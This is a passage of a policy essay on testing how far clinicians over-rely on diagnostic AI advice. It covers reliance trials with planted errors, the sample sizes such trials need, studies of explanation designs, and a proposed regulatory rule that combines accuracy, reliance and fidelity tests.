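Researchers have already run trials with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training. Such tests are still uncommon. A 2026 review of AI for one type of gut lesion, *Artificial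 Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*, found no study designed to check whether wrong advice could overturn a correct reading.

### How many errors the test needs

Suppose 20 clinicians each read 60 cases with a model that is 95% accurate. Each sees three errors, so the model's advice is wrong in 60 decisions. If the clinicians follow the wrong advice half the time, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. If the manufacturer raises the share of cases with errors to 30%, there are 360 such decisions and the margin falls to about 5 points.

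Both margins are too optimistic because they treat every decision as independent. Some clinicians accept advice more readily than others, and some errors are harder to spot. If each of these differences accounts for a tenth of the variation in the results, the margin becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √( r(1 − r) × [0.1/c + 0.1/e + 0.8/(c × e)] )

Here r is the rate of over-reliance, c is the number of clinicians and e is the number of different errors. The table assumes that r is 50%.

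| Clinicians | Different errors | Decisions on wrong advice | Margin if independent | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | ±13 points | ±22 points |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | ±4 points | ±18 points |
| 20 | 18 | 360 | ±5 points | ±11 points |
| 20 | 36 | 720 | ±4 points | ±9 points |

Recruiting ten times as many clinicians barely improves the measurement of reliance if they all see the same three errors. A rule should therefore set a minimum for the number of different errors as well as the number of clinicians.

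Clinicians who find that almost a third of the advice is wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test could underestimate over-reliance. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely errs.

Each clinician would have to read 360 cases to meet 18 errors at the natural rate of 5%. This would take a little over four hours at the pace of the participants in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study, who took about 43 seconds per film with text explanations. A manufacturer could ask a smaller group to do this over several sessions and compare their over-reliance with that of the main group. With only ten clinicians, the comparison would reveal a large difference but could easily miss a moderate one.

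The manufacturer would also have to adjust the test results for the model's real error rate. If clinicians follow half of all wrong advice, they will accept 150 errors per 1,000 cases in the test with 30% errors, but only 25 per 1,000 patients when the model is 95% accurate.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is cost. The test would take little of the clinicians' time, since each would need about 43 minutes to read 60 films, or about 14 hours in total for 20 clinicians. Finding suitable errors is harder. A 95%-accurate model makes 18 errors in about 360 cases, and every case needs a confirmed diagnosis. Manufacturers of higher-risk tools may well need that many confirmed cases anyway to prove accuracy. For a low-risk tool, the test might not be worth the expense, and regulators could exempt the tool.

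A manufacturer could also choose easy errors, such as a reported fracture in a plainly intact bone. To prevent this, an independent laboratory could randomly sample the model's errors on a hidden set of cases. Some of these errors would be impossible for any clinician to detect, but the results from the group reading without the software would show which ones.

Measurements of reliance can go out of date if an update changes the model's errors or a hospital gives a tool tested on specialists to junior doctors. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) warns that beginners are prone to over-reliance because they spot fewer errors, whereas experts may rely too little. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites one study in which the most junior readers gained most from AI and another in which inexperienced readers were the most easily misled.

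The rule could limit approval to the kinds of user who took part and require a new test after a major change to the model or display. But separate results for each group would be less precise. With 18 errors, splitting 20 clinicians into two groups of ten raises the margin from 11 points to about 14. Accuracy results also go out of date, so both tests would need repeating, which gives no reason to prefer accuracy. FDA's draft guidance already suggests that monitoring after sale could track changes in users' behaviour.

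Clinicians may also judge correctly when to trust a poor model. If a tool is right 60% of the time and clinicians reject all its errors, they would score perfectly on reliance while wasting time on 400 wrong suggestions per 1,000 patients. A reliance test alone cannot rule out such a tool, so the rule also needs a minimum standard of accuracy.

There is no agreed pass mark, and a single figure for every product would make little sense. An over-reliance rate of 20% means 10 accepted errors per 1,000 patients with a 95%-accurate model but 40 with an 80%-accurate one. The harm from each error also varies. Regulators could instead compare clinicians who use the product with clinicians who work alone, and require the manufacturer to justify in advance how many new mistakes are acceptable in return for the mistakes the software corrects. FDA already asks for clinically justified success criteria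 in its draft, without setting one figure for all devices.

The most serious objection may be that the rule would make clinicians responsible for the software's failures. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports the view of Christopher Myers and two co-authors that doctors must rely on AI to reduce errors and also take responsibility for deciding when to override it. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can reliably correct complex systems while caring for patients. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also warns against depending on people staying vigilant.

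These are good arguments against assuming that clinicians will catch errors, but a reliance test checks that assumption. If clinicians accept half of the model's mistakes, the manufacturer has to improve the product or restrict its use before selling it. However, a hospital or court might later cite a good test result against a doctor who missed an error, so the rule should state that the results describe the product and do not set a standard of care for individuals.

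*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem, that doctors often neither fully accept nor fully reject a recommendation. They may adopt part of it, or respond to a wrong diagnosis by ordering a test that turns out to help the patient. The software may also have a different role in the clinic than in the experiment. The paper recommends keeping reliance measures but making the tests more realistic. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis in their own words, as they do for real patients, instead of clicking to accept the model's. Independent specialists could then score what each radiologist would have done next.

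### Alternatives to explanations

Under this standard, a manufacturer could try a heat map, a written explanation, a warning about the model's limits or the advice alone, and keep whichever design led to the best decisions. Three recent experiments tested alternatives to conventional explanations, and none showed that its design made people better at rejecting wrong advice.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether disclosing a model's limitations helps. In October 2025, 418 lay people in the UK each looked at 15 cases from a model that detects melanoma. Every case came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a saliency map. Before they started, participants received one of five introductions:

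- no example predictions
- examples of confident predictions
- examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph slightly could greatly change the prediction.

People who saw the demonstration rated trust and accuracy differently case by case from those who saw no examples, but the effect on calibration depended on which measure of the model's performance the researchers used as the benchmark. The introductions made no difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers had adjusted for how readily participants trusted AI beforehand. Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases.

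Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the benchmarks, compared with about 3% for the introductions. But several of those benchmarks, such as the model's accuracy on the cases seen, differed between the sets, so the distances would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The gap is much smaller for the ratings themselves, where the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions another 5.4%.

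More importantly for a rule on reliance, participants rated the predictions but never made a diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure would stop anyone from following a wrong prediction.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, did measure reliance when they tested the two-step workflow, in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice. The 298 participants, mostly young adults recruited online, used grades and personal details to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated system gave them advice, which was wrong for four of the students. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others followed the two-step workflow and could change their answers after seeing it. Half of each group also saw the three facts that best fitted the prediction.

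The two-step workflow increased over-reliance. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high as when participants saw the advice immediately (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. The workflow result conflicts with earlier research, including a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with AI less often when they answered first. The task was not medical, nothing was at stake, and everyone saw the same four errors, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

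If asking people for their own answer before showing them advice changes how they respond to the advice, a reliance test that adds this step to a one-step product won't measure how people rely on that product in normal use. Spillner and colleagues recommend evaluating a design in the workflow where people will use it. Stated trust was only weakly related to how often participants agreed with the advice (a correlation of 0.25).

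The third alternative gives clinicians confirmed cases to compare with their own patient. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues tested it with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024). Each physician read 12 chest X-rays and chose from 14 diagnoses. They read three X-rays without assistance, three with the model's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional saliency map, and three with the diagnosis and four X-rays in which other physicians had confirmed that condition. The model was right on two thirds of the cases.

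| Display | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that confirmed cases work best, and report an "overall" accuracy of 70% with them. That figure is close to the accuracy when the advice was right. When right and wrong advice are combined, accuracy is about 55% with confirmed cases and 52% with the diagnosis alone. The margins of error are 12 points or more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

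They also infer that physicians relied on their own expertise when the model was wrong, since their accuracy was about the same with and without its advice. But physicians working alone were right on only 24% of those X-rays, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. These figures also combine physicians who chose the model's wrong diagnosis with those who chose a different wrong one, and a reliance test would have to count the two groups separately.

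The idea still deserves a larger trial. The four confirmed X-rays give the physician a quick way to check the model's diagnosis, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it. A fidelity standard could not test the X-rays, because they do not describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

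### What each test would find in a biased model

The three standards would reveal different things about a model like the one in Jabbour's experiment, which reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are 80 or over, and 40 of those 100 have pneumonia. The model reports pneumonia in all 100, so it is right about 40 of them. It is right about 855 of the 900 younger patients (95%).

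| Test | What it would find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the heat map | The map reflects the model, so it passes | How often the model is wrong and whether clinicians notice |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | The failure in older patients |
| Accuracy by age | 40% in patients aged 80 or over | The cause, and whether clinicians would correct the errors |
| Reliance on right and wrong advice | Clinicians accept many of the false alarms | The cause |

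The model makes 105 errors, 60 of them in the older patients. If the laboratory drew 18 errors at random, about ten would come from this group, so the reliance test would probably expose the problem. Measuring accuracy by age would expose it with less work.

Neither test would work if the manufacturer had collected no X-rays from patients over 80. A faithful heat map might then be the only warning, because it could highlight the bones in younger patients' X-rays too. A specialist reviewing hundreds of maps before approval might notice this and ask for X-rays from older people. The heat map's fidelity score alone would not prompt that request, since a map that accurately reveals a bad model gets a good score.

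### A combined rule

A combined rule could use each test for a separate decision:

1. Accuracy would determine whether the product can go on sale. The manufacturer would report results for important groups of patients, at new hospitals and on different equipment.
2. Reliance would determine which display clinicians see. The manufacturer would compare its chosen display with the advice alone and with no software, using the same cases.
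3. Fidelity would determine whether the manufacturer may describe an explanation as the model's reasons. An explanation that failed could appear only as general medical information, with a label saying so.

Under this rule, the confirmed X-rays in Solomon and colleagues' experiment would need no fidelity test, because they are not presented as explanations of the model. A manufacturer could not present the text that GPT-4V wrote for the skin classifier as the classifier's reasons, but could still offer it as background information if it did not lead the intended users to accept too many errors. The text would probably not meet that condition for lay users, because it misled them more than the prediction alone did.

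The rule would require a faithful explanation where people need the real reasons, such as when a model helps decide who receives scarce treatment. Specialists could also use faithful explanations to check a model for shortcuts before approval, whether or not clinicians later see the explanations.

After approval, the manufacturer would monitor accuracy continuously and repeat the reliance test when a change to the model, the display or the users could affect the result. Hospitals could reuse older test cases for training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends practising with deliberately wrong AI advice. Clinicians who had trained on a case could not take part in a later test that used it.

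In the US, such a rule would apply only to software that FDA regulates as a device. A language model that qualified for the independent-review exclusion would be exempt from all three tests, even if doctors accepted its mistakes because of its explanations. To cover such products, Congress would have to narrow the exclusion or make it depend on evidence of how clinicians respond to the advice.
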